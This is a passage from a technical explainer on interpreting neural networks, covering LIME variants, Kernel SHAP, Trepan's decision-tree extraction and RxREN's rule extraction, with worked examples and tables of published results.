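*DLIME* (2019) removes the randomness. It groups real training examples into clusters and fits the linear formula to the cluster that the input belongs to. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compared DLIME with other variants on eight tabular data sets. It measured repeatability by the cosine similarity between the weights from repeated runs, where 1 means that the weights keep the same proportions. DLIME scored 1.000 on every data set because its procedure has no randomness. But its R² was lower than ordinary LIME's on four of the eight, for example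 0.76 against 0.89 on a diabetes data set. DLIME also needs training data, and its explanations depend on how the clustering divides them, which a user who sees the same answer every time may not realize.

Ordinary LIME scored between 0.980 and 0.999 in the same comparison, including 0.997 on breast cancer data, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' results. Much of the difference is probably due to the use of different measures. Large weights dominate the cosine similarity, while a list of five features can change when two small weights swap places.

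### Vanishing weights in image explanations

For images the problem can be much worse. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explained one image twice, with 16,384 perturbations each time. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4. This index is the number of features two lists share, divided by the number that appear in at least one list. Two lists of five with three features in common score 0.43.

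Tan and colleagues attribute the instability to how LIME weights its perturbations. In their formulation, each switched-off patch multiplies a perturbation's weight by q = exp(−1/σ²). LIME's usual width for images, σ = 0.25, makes q about one ten-millionth. LIME's perturbations switch off about half of the patches, so for an image with 20 patches, a typical perturbation has a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two perturbations in 100,000 have at most one patch off, so a sample of 16,384 will usually contain none. The data then hardly affect the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls LIME's weights for the patches toward zero.

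Tan and colleagues build the weighting into the sampling. Their method, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + q) and counts all the perturbations equally. In the limit this gives the same weights as LIME, the equivalence that simplified the two-of-three calculation, but they prove that the weights converge exponentially faster when the fit includes a penalty. At σ = 1, each patch stays in place 73% of the time, which gives a useful variety of images. At σ = 0.25, however, their formula implies that all but about two draws in a million would be the unaltered image, so better sampling can't extract much information from a neighborhood that narrow.

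GLIME also allows other sampling distributions, such as Gaussian noise centered on the input. LIME's perturbations all lie between the input and a reference, such as an all-gray image, so changing the reference can change the explanation. Sampling around the input removes this dependence on the reference.

GLIME has less room to improve on LIME for tabular data because LIME's default kernel there is wide. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 18 combinations of tabular data sets and neural networks, and the average R² was 0.502 for each.

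### Small changes to the input

Even with unlimited perturbations and a fixed kernel width, two very similar inputs can get different explanations. Some of these differences are justified because the network may behave differently at the two inputs. Others arise because the inputs fall on opposite sides of the edge of one of LIME's bins. In the linear example, moving the feature from just below 0 to just above it changed the weight from −3.33 to 3.33, although the slope stayed the same.

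Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared each input's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbors. For ordinary LIME on handwritten digits, the average cosine similarity was 0.65, compared with 0.98 for repeated runs on the same input. On the Iris flower data, the figures were 0.74 and 0.99. Most of the variation on these two data sets therefore came from changing the input. The comparison doesn't show how much of this variation was justified and how much came from LIME's bins.

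Khadka and colleagues added a little random noise to the input instead and compared the five most important features before and after. LIME's average Jaccard index was 0.88, but for one network trained on forest-cover data it was only 0.31. The second explanation also uses a new random sample, so this test doesn't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of resampling.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), solves nearly the same regression as LIME but has no kernel width to choose. It estimates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a group's winnings among its members. If we switch on a network's features one at a time in random order, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when we switch it on.

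If the conditions in the two-of-three network come on one at a time, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the second one comes on. Each condition is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The three values add up to 1, which is the difference between the output with all three conditions on and the output with all three off.

Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same values if a perturbation with k of its d features on has the weight

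π(k) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out, the software handles these two cases as exact constraints. The formula's constant must equal the network's output with everything off, and the constant plus all the weights must equal the output for the input itself. Kernel SHAP's surrogate is therefore always exact at the explained input, unlike LIME's. Kernel SHAP also uses no penalty and does not divide numerical features into bins.

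LIME's kernel gives a perturbation steadily less weight as more features are turned off, while Kernel SHAP's weight falls and then rises again. With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a perturbation a weight of 0.1 if one or nine features are on, but only 0.0014 if five are on. It isn't a more local version of LIME, because it weights nearly empty inputs as heavily as inputs close to the original.

In the two-of-three network, if each condition stays on with probability m, LIME gives each condition a weight of 2m(1 − m). The average of this weight over all values of m from 0 to 1 is 1/3, which is the Shapley value. Kernel SHAP in effect averages over neighborhoods of every size, whereas a LIME user picks one size.

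Lundberg and Lee justify their kernel by a set of axioms, such as that the weights must add up to the change in output and that a feature missing from the input must get zero weight. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of kernel matters in practice, because LIME's exponential kernel divides non-linear effects among the features differently. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that several kernels, not just the Shapley kernel, lead to recognizable quantities. Equal weighting, which gave 0.5 for two-of-three, produces the Banzhaf value from game theory.

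With the axioms, the user doesn't have to choose a width but must still decide what replaces a feature that is switched off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that Kernel SHAP's correctness depends on this decision.

### Why no single approximation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju generalize this comparison to eight popular explanation methods in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). These include LIME, Kernel SHAP and several methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Han and colleagues show that all eight approximate the network locally with a simpler function, and differ only in the neighborhood they use and how they measure error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method can be optimal across all neighborhoods.

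The two-of-three network shows why. Among the four combinations with at most one condition off, the constant formula g = 1 matches the network perfectly, while the formula −0.25 + 0.5(a + b + c) is off by 0.25 on each. Over all eight combinations, the constant has a total squared error of 4, and the other formula has only 0.5. The network isn't linear, so no linear formula matches it on every combination, and improving the fit in one region can worsen it in another.

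So it makes little sense to ask which method is most faithful without specifying a neighborhood. A bank that wants to know which small changes would alter a decision needs a narrow neighborhood, while an auditor looking for features that matter across many similar applicants needs a wider one. One method may still be better than the others in every neighborhood a particular user cares about, so the theorem does not imply that all methods are equally good.

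*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) is more pessimistic. It counts an explanation as informative if the user learns something about the network from it that the prediction alone does not reveal. Under weak assumptions about the network, common explanation methods fail this test because too many different functions fit the same explanation. They pass if the user already knows that the network is simple or that its output changes smoothly. The paper conjectures that a network can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple.

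### Trees and curves as local surrogates

A more flexible surrogate is an obvious fix if straight lines are the problem. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use neural decision trees. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbations and rewrite it as a small neural network, with one unit for each test and one for each leaf. They then replace each hard yes/no test with a smooth transition and train the whole network by gradient descent to match the outputs of the network being explained.

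They tested this on networks with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R² for four of the methods, two with linear surrogates and two with trees.

| Data set | LIME (linear) | GLIME (linear) | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
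| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The neural tree beat ordinary LIME on seven of the eight data sets. On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of the improvement. GLIME, which changes only the sampling and keeps LIME's linear formula, achieved more than half of the neural tree's average gain over LIME. Khadka and colleagues found no advantage for GLIME, so its gain may depend on the networks and settings. The neural tree's explanations were also less repeatable on some data, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 on Digits compared with 0.98 for LIME.

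The neural tree's smooth tests send every input partly down several branches, so a single path doesn't determine the output. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the tree remains readable because a user can still trace a path from the root to a leaf, but they measured fidelity and the consistency of the explanations, not how well people understood them.

Another problem arises when the explanation is one importance value per feature, as in their consistency measures. The R² of 0.96 is for the tree, which the reader doesn't see. Reducing a tree for the two-of-three network to three equal importance values would hide the rule again.

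In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) present HF-LIME, which builds the surrogate from hinge functions such as max(0, age − 50). This function is zero up to age 50 and rises in a straight line afterwards. HF-LIME can also multiply hinges to represent interactions. It draws perturbations from a ball around the input by choosing a random direction and then a distance, with short distances more likely when the kernel is narrow.

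Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, which uses the same kind of sampling as HF-LIME but keeps a linear surrogate. They used five data sets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths. HF-LIME's error, measured as the root mean squared difference from the model's output, was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. LEMON's was 47% lower, so most of the improvement came from the sampling, which doesn't make the explanation harder to read. The hinges reduced the remaining error by 32%, but they didn't always help. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default kernel width, HF-LIME's error was higher than LEMON's (0.287 compared with 0.228).

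A single hinge is still easy to read, as in "above age 50, each further year adds 0.02 to the risk", but products of hinges are much harder. Shrestha and colleagues write that such models are about as interpretable as linear ones, but they did not test this with readers. They also combine the coefficients of all hinges involving a feature into one value. If they simply add the coefficients, the result can be badly wrong. For example, the straight line x − 5 equals max(0, x − 5) − max(0, 5 − x), and the two coefficients, 1 and −1, add up to zero.

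### Sampling at the decision boundary

Khadka and colleagues also use a linear surrogate, but they fit it near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They argue that an explanation of a classification should describe this boundary. If the input is far from the boundary, LIME's nearby perturbations may all belong to the same class and give little information about what would change the prediction.

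Their method, ABLE, relies on adversarial attacks, which are searches for the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class. For two classes it works as follows:

1. It creates 150 points close to the input by adding a small amount of random noise.
2. It attacks each point until the predicted class flips.
3. It attacks the resulting point until the class flips back. The last two points form an adversarial pair, with one on each side of the boundary.
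4. It fits a logistic regression, a linear formula passed through the logistic function, to all the pairs.

The idea carries over to the two-of-three network if an attack switches one condition at a time. Starting from (1, 1, 1), the first attack has to switch off two conditions and might end at (1, 0, 0). The second switches one back on and ends at (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1). Each such pair has one combination with one condition on and another with two. A linear formula fitted to all these pairs gives the three conditions equal weights and sets the threshold at 1.5 conditions, so it classifies all eight combinations correctly. LIME's formula for q = 0.1 stays above 0.5 for all eight, so it would never predict class 0.

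Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE, which differ in the attack they use. The most faithful version had an average R² of 0.906 over the 18 combinations of data set and network, compared with 0.502 for LIME. At least one version came first in 16 of the 18. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because the researchers tested each method on perturbations from its own neighborhood, and ABLE uses a small one. When they added slight noise to the input, the four versions had average Jaccard indices between 0.90 and 0.93, compared with 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for GLIME.

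Three of the four versions need the network's gradients, so they don't work when users can only query the network. The fourth, which uses only queries, had an average R² of 0.831 and took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

ABLE's formula is as easy to read as LIME's, but its weights describe which combination of changes separates the two classes at the nearest boundary. A loan applicant who was only just refused probably wants to know this. If an applicant is far from the boundary, though, the weights describe quite different applicants, and a feature that strongly affects this applicant's predicted risk may have almost no weight.

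## How does Trepan grow a decision tree by questioning a network?

Trepan learns its decision tree from labeled examples, much as C4.5 does, except that the labels come from the network. When it has too few examples, it can make up new inputs, called queries, and have the network classify them. LIME also fits a surrogate to made-up inputs, but it starts from a single input, while Trepan creates new queries for each branch of the tree.

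### Why ordinary trees run out of examples

Each test in a tree divides the training examples, so later tests are chosen using fewer of them. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data covered 303 patients, and they trained on about 273 at a time. After four tests that each divide the patients evenly, only about 17 are left in a branch. With 13 features to choose from, one may separate those 17 patients neatly by chance.

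*Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008) demonstrates the problem on an artificial task about robots. A robot belongs to the target class if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. The training set contains 124 of the 432 possible robots. C4.5 tested jacket color first, which correctly classified the 29 robots with red jackets. This test also split the other 95 into three groups by color, each too small to reveal the rule about shapes, and C4.5 went on to test irrelevant features such as whether the robot was smiling. Its tree classified 76% of the 432 robots correctly.

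A neural network trained on the same 124 robots classified all 432 correctly. Dancey then used ExTree, a descendant of Trepan, to extract a tree from the network, adding 500 queries at each node. The tree also classified all 432 robots correctly.

### Making the queries

Trepan first runs the training examples through the network and replaces their labels with the network's predictions. It then models the marginal distribution of each feature, which is how often each value occurs regardless of the other features. It counts the values of discrete features in the training data. For continuous features, it uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every training value and adds the curves.

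A query for a node must satisfy every test on the path from the root to that node. Suppose the path requires "sex = female" and "age > 50". Trepan sets sex to female, draws an age from the part of the distribution above 50, and draws every other feature from its own distribution. If 17 training examples reach the node and the minimum is 1,000 examples, Trepan adds 983 queries before choosing the node's test.

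An m-of-n test on the path complicates this, because an input can pass it in several ways. In Craven's thesis, Trepan picks conditions at random, favoring the more likely ones, and makes them true until the test is satisfied. It then draws the remaining values at random. For the test "at least 2 of a, b, c", with each condition true half the time, it makes two conditions true and draws the third freely, so (1, 1, 1) appears in half of the queries. If Trepan instead drew whole inputs and kept those that pass, (1, 1, 1) would make up a quarter of the kept inputs. The procedure therefore favors inputs that satisfy more conditions than necessary in this example, although Craven writes that it samples the features' joint distribution given the constraints.

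If several m-of-n tests on one path shared features, it could be very hard to find any input that satisfies them all, so Trepan never uses the same feature in two such tests on a path.

### Choosing a test

A good test separates inputs that the network puts in different classes. Trepan measures this with entropy, which is 0 when all the labels at a node agree and 1 when two classes are equally common:

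H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of inputs with label k. The gain of a test is the entropy at the node minus the average entropy of its branches, weighted by the share of inputs in each branch. The original version of Trepan uses C4.5's gain ratio:

gain ratio = gain / entropy of the branch sizes

The division corrects a bias toward tests with many outcomes. Craven's thesis drops it, since all of Trepan's tests have two outcomes.

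Trepan first finds the best test with a single condition and then tries to improve it by one of two moves, both borrowed from an earlier tree learner called ID2-of-3:

- add a condition and leave m unchanged, so that "2 of a, b" becomes "2 of a, b, c"
- add a condition and raise m by one, so that "2 of a, b" becomes "3 of a, b, c"

The search is greedy, which means that it takes the best available improvement at each step and never plans ahead. In the two-of-three network, with all eight inputs equally common, it goes as follows:

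| Test | Label 1 among inputs that pass | Label 1 among inputs that fail | Gain | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| at least 1 of a, b | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| at least 2 of a, b | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| at least 2 of a, b, c | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three conditions tie for first place, so suppose Trepan starts with a. Adding b gives either of the two middle tests, which also tie. One more move from either one gives "at least 2 of a, b, c", which separates the classes perfectly. The finished tree has one internal node (a node with a test), while a tree limited to single conditions needs five.

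The thesis version keeps the two best candidates at each step instead of one. Craven argues that a search for "at least two of three conditions are false" might otherwise start from "condition a is true" and miss its target. But that search can still reach "at least two are true", which makes the same division with the branches swapped. Craven tested the wider search in an improved ID2-of-3. It made no significant difference to accuracy on five data sets and lowered accuracy on a sixth.

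### Which branch to grow, and when to stop

Many tree learners finish one branch before they start on the next. Trepan has a limit on the size of the tree, so it expands the most promising node first. It gives each waiting node n a score:

score(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree currently agrees with the network. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that reach the node and on which the tree and the network disagree. If 40% of inputs reach a node with 90% fidelity, its score is 0.04. If 10% reach another node with 70% fidelity, its score is 0.03, so Trepan expands the first node before the second.

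On all six data sets Craven tested, growing trees one whole level at a time gave about the same fidelity as growing them best-first. The main benefit of best-first growth is that the user can stop at any number of nodes.

Trepan has two stopping rules. The first turns a node into a leaf when nearly all inputs there seem to get the same label from the network. If p is the true share of the most common label, Trepan keeps querying until

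Prob(p < 1 − ε) < δ

Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, which requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs share a label. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 inputs are enough if they all have the same label. In the two-of-three example, both branches of the m-of-n test pass this check, so the tree is complete.

The second rule is the limit on internal nodes, which the user sets. The thesis version also holds back some training examples. It compares the trees of every size produced during growth and returns the one that agrees with the network most often on those examples.

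### The original experiment

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four problems with two classes each:

- diagnosing heart disease (303 patients, 13 features)
- recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins (468 examples, 57 features)
- recognizing stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples, 64 features)
- telling Democrats from Republicans in the US Congress by their votes (435 members, 15 features)

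They removed the most predictive vote, on physician fees, to make the last problem harder. The networks had either no hidden units or one layer of up to 40, whichever worked best in cross-validation. Trepan considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test and could use at most 15 internal nodes. For comparison, C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned trees directly from the original labels. All figures are percentages on held-out examples.

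| Data set | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 95.9 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the directly trained trees on all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter data set. The advantage must come from the network, since Trepan had no other source of labels.

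For a reader who wants to find the network's mistakes, the fidelity column can mislead. With two classes, the tree and the network disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

share of cases both get wrong = (network error + tree error − disagreement) / 2

On the heart data this gives 13.9%, so the trees repeated about 90% of the networks' mistakes. On the promoter data it gives about 3.8%, compared with a network error of 9.4%. Those trees repeated only about 40% of the networks' mistakes, even though their fidelity was 85.7%.

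Craven and Shavlik measured each tree's size by the number of internal nodes and by the number of conditions in its tests. A single-feature test counts as one condition, and an m-of-n test counts as n.

| Data set | Trepan nodes | C4.5 nodes | ID2-of-3 nodes | Trepan conditions | C4.5 conditions | ID2-of-3 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
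| Promoters | 9.2 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 47.5 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 155.0 | 66.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 | 455.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 77.3 |

Trepan's trees had the fewest nodes on every data set, partly because they were limited to 15. By number of conditions, they were about as large as C4.5's on two data sets, twice as large on the promoter data and much smaller on the protein-coding data.

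### A network that predicts exchange rates

In the first experiment, Craven and Shavlik trained the networks themselves. Craven's thesis also applies Trepan to a network that Andreas Weigend and colleagues had built to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. This network started with 69 input features, such as interest rates and stock indices, and still used 20 of them after training. The network output a number, but Trepan only had to describe whether the network predicted that the rate would rise or fall the next day.

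On 216 days held back for testing, the network was right 61.6% of the time and Trepan's tree 60.6%, a difference of two days. C4.5 reached 52.8%, no better than predicting that each day would repeat the previous day's movement. The improved ID2-of-3 reached 59.3%, but its tree had 78 internal nodes and 303 conditions, compared with 5 nodes and 14 conditions in Trepan's.

The test period was short, and none of the differences in accuracy was significant at the 5% level. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, an article on the same study, reports that the tree is as accurate as the network. However, the tree isn't a close copy of the network, since its fidelity was only about 80%. The first node alone achieved nearly that, and later nodes barely improved it.

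Craven attributes this to the network's many predictions close to zero, where a slight change turns "up" into "down". In a trading simulation, following the tree earned about as much as following the network, which suggests that their predictions mostly matched on the large movements.

### What limits the trees

Trepan draws each feature value in a query independently. In Dancey's example of house prices, this could produce a house with one bedroom and five bathrooms. The network will classify such a house, and the tree may then use nodes to copy classifications that nobody needs.

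The clearest case in Craven's thesis is a group of 20 networks that jointly diagnosed faults in telephone lines. The features were strongly related, and Trepan's fidelity was 89.3%. Fidelity rose to over 95% when Craven turned the queries off and used only the relabeled training data. On three of the other five data sets, turning the queries off clearly lowered fidelity. As a partial remedy, the thesis version of Trepan re-estimates the distributions at a node from the training examples that reach it, but this made almost no difference to fidelity in the tests.

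The greedy search causes a different kind of error. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b holds, and ignores c. Tested alone, a, b and c all have a gain of zero, so the search picks the first one by chance. If it picks c, neither of the two moves raises the gain, and the tree wastes a node on c. More queries can't prevent this because the true gain is zero.

M-of-n tests make trees compact but often hard to understand. One of Craven's sample trees for protein coding has only two internal nodes. The first tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the second whether at least 14 of 28 do. Many of the conditions are negative, such as the absence of a certain three-letter sequence. Expressing the second test as plain if-then rules would take about 40 million rules, one for each choice of 14 conditions from the 28. The m-of-n form is shorter, but few people could say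 what it means for a given piece of DNA.

The ban on repeating features also has a drawback. In another of Dancey's robot problems, the task is to decide whether *exactly* two of six conditions hold. Two m-of-n tests would be enough, "at least 2 of 6" followed by "at least 3 of 6", but Trepan can't put both on the same path.

Limiting the tree's size makes it easier to read but lowers its fidelity to the network. For networks that predicted the stress of letters in English words, fidelity rose steadily as Craven allowed more nodes. On the original four data sets, the thesis version used up to 31 nodes and at least 10,000 inputs per test, and its fidelity was 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points higher than in the first experiment. The largest gain was on the promoters, where the average tree grew from about 24 conditions to 106, compared with seven in C4.5's trees.

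### Later ways of extracting trees

Most of Trepan's successors still query the network, but they generate the queries differently or build a different kind of tree. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists versions that generate examples with genetic algorithms or use fuzzy tests, in which an input can partly satisfy a condition. *X-TREPAN* (2015) extends the method to regression, where the network's output is a number.

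*ANN-DT* (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999) had already handled numerical outputs. It creates queries by interpolating between training examples instead of drawing each feature separately, which should keep them closer to realistic inputs. It can also choose tests by how strongly each feature affects the network's output. In three case studies, it compared favorably with CART, a standard tree learner.

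Dancey's ExTree keeps Trepan's sampling but uses single-feature tests. It grows a large tree and then prunes it, using made-up inputs to help decide which branches to remove. Dancey tested it on 12 data sets and measured how much each step contributed. The averages below are calculated from the separate results.

| How the tree was trained | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| On the original labels | 80.5% |
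| On the network's labels | 86.3% |
| With as many queries as training examples | 87.6% |
| With four times as many queries | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from relabeling, which is much simpler than generating queries. The effect of the queries varied widely. On the Balance Scale data, four times as many queries as examples raised fidelity from 77.4% to 88.1%. These data contain every combination of four features with five values each, so drawing the features independently does no harm. On sonar data, the same number of queries lowered fidelity from 77.9% to 76.5%. Dancey attributes the drop to the tree becoming more faithful on rare inputs and less faithful on common ones.

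The experiment also included a baseline, a C4.5 tree trained on the true labels. On the Iris flower data, ExTree's fidelity was 97.0%, and the C4.5 tree agreed with the network just as often. The network and the C4.5 tree had both learned an easy problem well, so extracting a tree from the network did not improve fidelity.

Dancey's ExLMT puts a logistic regression in each leaf instead of a fixed class. This raised fidelity on the diabetes data to 98.3%, from 92.4% with ExTree, but the reader has to understand a formula at the end of each path as well as the path itself.

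*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) avoids treating features as unrelated by modeling the training inputs as a mixture of groups, each with its own bell curve for every feature. Height and weight are still independent within a group, but one group can contain short, light people and another tall, heavy ones. The mixture also allows direct sampling from the part of the input space that belongs to a node, however deep the node is. Born-again trees, an older method, sample from the whole distribution and discard whatever doesn't reach the node, which leaves few new examples for deep tests.

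These trees had higher fidelity than CART's in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. For neural networks, their F1 score for agreement was 0.956 against CART's 0.949 on breast cancer data, and 0.997 against 0.964 on skin diseases.

The trees were also more repeatable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same random forest, a model of diabetes risk, and compared the tests at corresponding nodes. With 20,000 samples per test, 67% of the tests were identical across trees, compared with 25% for born-again trees. About a third of the tests still differed, so users should be careful about interpreting any single test.

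They also prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree approaches the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. Craven had listed the lack of strong theoretical guarantees among Trepan's limitations. The theorem guarantees repeatability but not fidelity, because the greedy tree may itself be a poor copy of the model. It also assumes that no two tests tie for best, so it doesn't cover networks as symmetrical as two-of-three.

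A tree with high fidelity may still use conditions that mean little to its readers, and the number of nodes doesn't reveal this. *Trepan Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2020) tries to make the trees easier to understand by giving the algorithm an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate.

Other tools still build on extracted trees. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) turns a tree into linear constraints, so that a user can ask about cases that are only partly specified. In one example, a tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room's temperature and the warmth that a heater adds. If the room is at −10°C, REASONX can calculate that the heater must add between 10 and 110 degrees for the water to be liquid. When the tree is a surrogate, such an answer applies to the network only if the tree's fidelity is high. State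 and colleagues therefore estimate fidelity for each leaf, as the probability that the network gives the same label as the tree there. A user can then see whether an answer depends on a part of the tree that copies the network badly.

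## How does RxREN find rules by removing inputs?

RxREN, which Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar introduced in 2012, uses only the training examples, whereas Trepan runs the network on made-up inputs. RxREN sets one input to zero in every example and checks which examples the network then misclassifies. If there are few, it discards the input. If there are many, the input's original values in those examples give the range that matters for each class.

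### From removed inputs to rules

The method has two phases. The first four steps prune the network's inputs and find the ranges, and the other three build and refine the rules.

1. Run the training examples through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Set each input to zero in turn and count how many of these examples the network now gets wrong.
3. Remove the input with the lowest count. If accuracy holds up, repeat steps 1 to 3 with the remaining inputs. If not, put the input back and stop.
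4. For each remaining input, take the examples that fail without it and sort them by class. The smallest and largest values of the input in a class form its range for that class.
5. Join all the ranges for a class with AND to make one rule. The rules form an if/else chain, and the last class is the default.
6. Drop a condition if the rules classify the examples at least as well without it.
7. Shift the limits of the remaining ranges where this makes the rules more accurate.

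Later papers differ on some details. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) gives the limit in step 3 as a 1% loss of accuracy. *Rule Extraction from Neural Network Using Input Data Ranges Recursively* (Chakraborty, Biswas and Purkayastha, 2018) reuses the pruning step in a new method, but accepts no loss of accuracy. When several inputs tie for the lowest count, this method removes them all together. RxREN's input pruning is also an optional first stage of DeepRED.

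In *Novel algorithms for Knowledge discovery from neural networks in Classification problems*, Augasta (2013) lists not having to retrain the network after pruning as an advantage. Another advantage is speed, because the search for ranges uses only the examples that fail. The drawback is that a few examples can determine a range. Zilke points out that the rest of the training data doesn't affect the rules until the last step.

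The last two steps also make it harder to find the network's mistakes. These steps compare the rules with the true answers, so a change that corrects one of the network's errors counts as an improvement. RxREN could avoid this by using the network's predictions as labels, as Trepan does.

### A worked example

The following network and data are invented. The network scores loan applicants by

score = income + savings + 0.1 × years at current address

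and approves those who score above 9.5. Income and savings are in thousands. All ten decisions are correct.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Years | Decision | Wrong without income? | Wrong without savings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 2 | approve | yes | no |
| B | 8 | 6 | 1 | approve | yes | yes |
| C | 7 | 4 | 3 | approve | yes | yes |
| D | 5 | 7 | 0 | approve | yes | yes |
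| E | 3 | 11 | 4 | approve | no | yes |
| F | 6 | 2 | 4 | refuse | no | no |
| G | 4 | 4 | 1 | refuse | no | no |
| H | 4 | 5 | 2 | refuse | no | no |
| I | 3 | 3 | 3 | refuse | no | no |
| J | 8 | 1 | 0 | refuse | no | no |

Setting years to zero changes no decision, so RxREN removes that input. Income and savings then tie, because setting either one to zero causes four errors. Removing both would make the network refuse everyone and lower its accuracy to 50%, so RxREN keeps both.

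The four applicants who fail without income have incomes from 5 to 12. The four who fail without savings have savings from 4 to 11. All of them are approvals, so only one class gets a rule:

IF 5 ≤ income ≤ 12 AND 4 ≤ savings ≤ 11 THEN approve, ELSE refuse

This rule is right for eight applicants and wrong for A and E. Dropping either condition would make it right for only seven, so RxREN keeps both. It then tries changing the limits. Lowering the savings limit to 3 lets A in and nobody else, so the rule is now right for nine. Lowering the income limit to 3 would let E in, but also G, H and I, so that limit stays at 5.

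### What one range per input cannot express

The approval rule still gets E wrong because the network adds income and savings together, so a lot of one makes up for little of the other. The network's boundary is therefore a sloping line, while the rule describes a rectangle. Any rectangle that contains both A and E also contains G, H and I, so no choice of limits makes this rule right for all ten.

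The restriction does more damage when a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two conditions, a and b, holds. Setting a to zero changes the output for (1, 0) and (1, 1). These inputs belong to different classes, but a is 1 in both, so both classes get the same range for a. The same happens with b. The initial rule for either class is therefore "a = 1 AND b = 1". If RxREN writes the rule for class 1 first, with 0 as the default, the result is wrong on three of the four inputs. If it writes the rule for class 0 first, with 1 as the default, the result is wrong only on (0, 0).

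Better ranges would not solve this. A rule for class 1 has to cover (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its ranges for a and b must each include both 0 and 1. The rule then covers all four input combinations. With one range per input, a single rule can match this network on at most three of the four. Two rules for class 1 could match it exactly, but RxREN writes only one per class.

RxREN does no better on the two-of-three network. Each condition affects the output only when exactly one of the other two holds, and the examples the network misclassifies without it all belong to class 1. RxREN starts with "a = 1 AND b = 1 AND c = 1", which agrees with the network on five of the eight rows. Dropping c raises this to six. Dropping b as well leaves it at six, so RxREN can end with "output whatever a is", the surrogate that earlier gave a wrong explanation for (0, 1, 1).

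These ranges also depend on what zero means. Setting an input to zero doesn't change an example whose value is already zero, so that example can't fail, which is why the condition "a = 0" never appeared above. Removing age treats every loan applicant as a newborn if age is in years, but as someone of average age if the data are scaled so that the average is zero. The scaling of the data can therefore change the rules RxREN finds for the same network.

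### Inputs that stand in for each other

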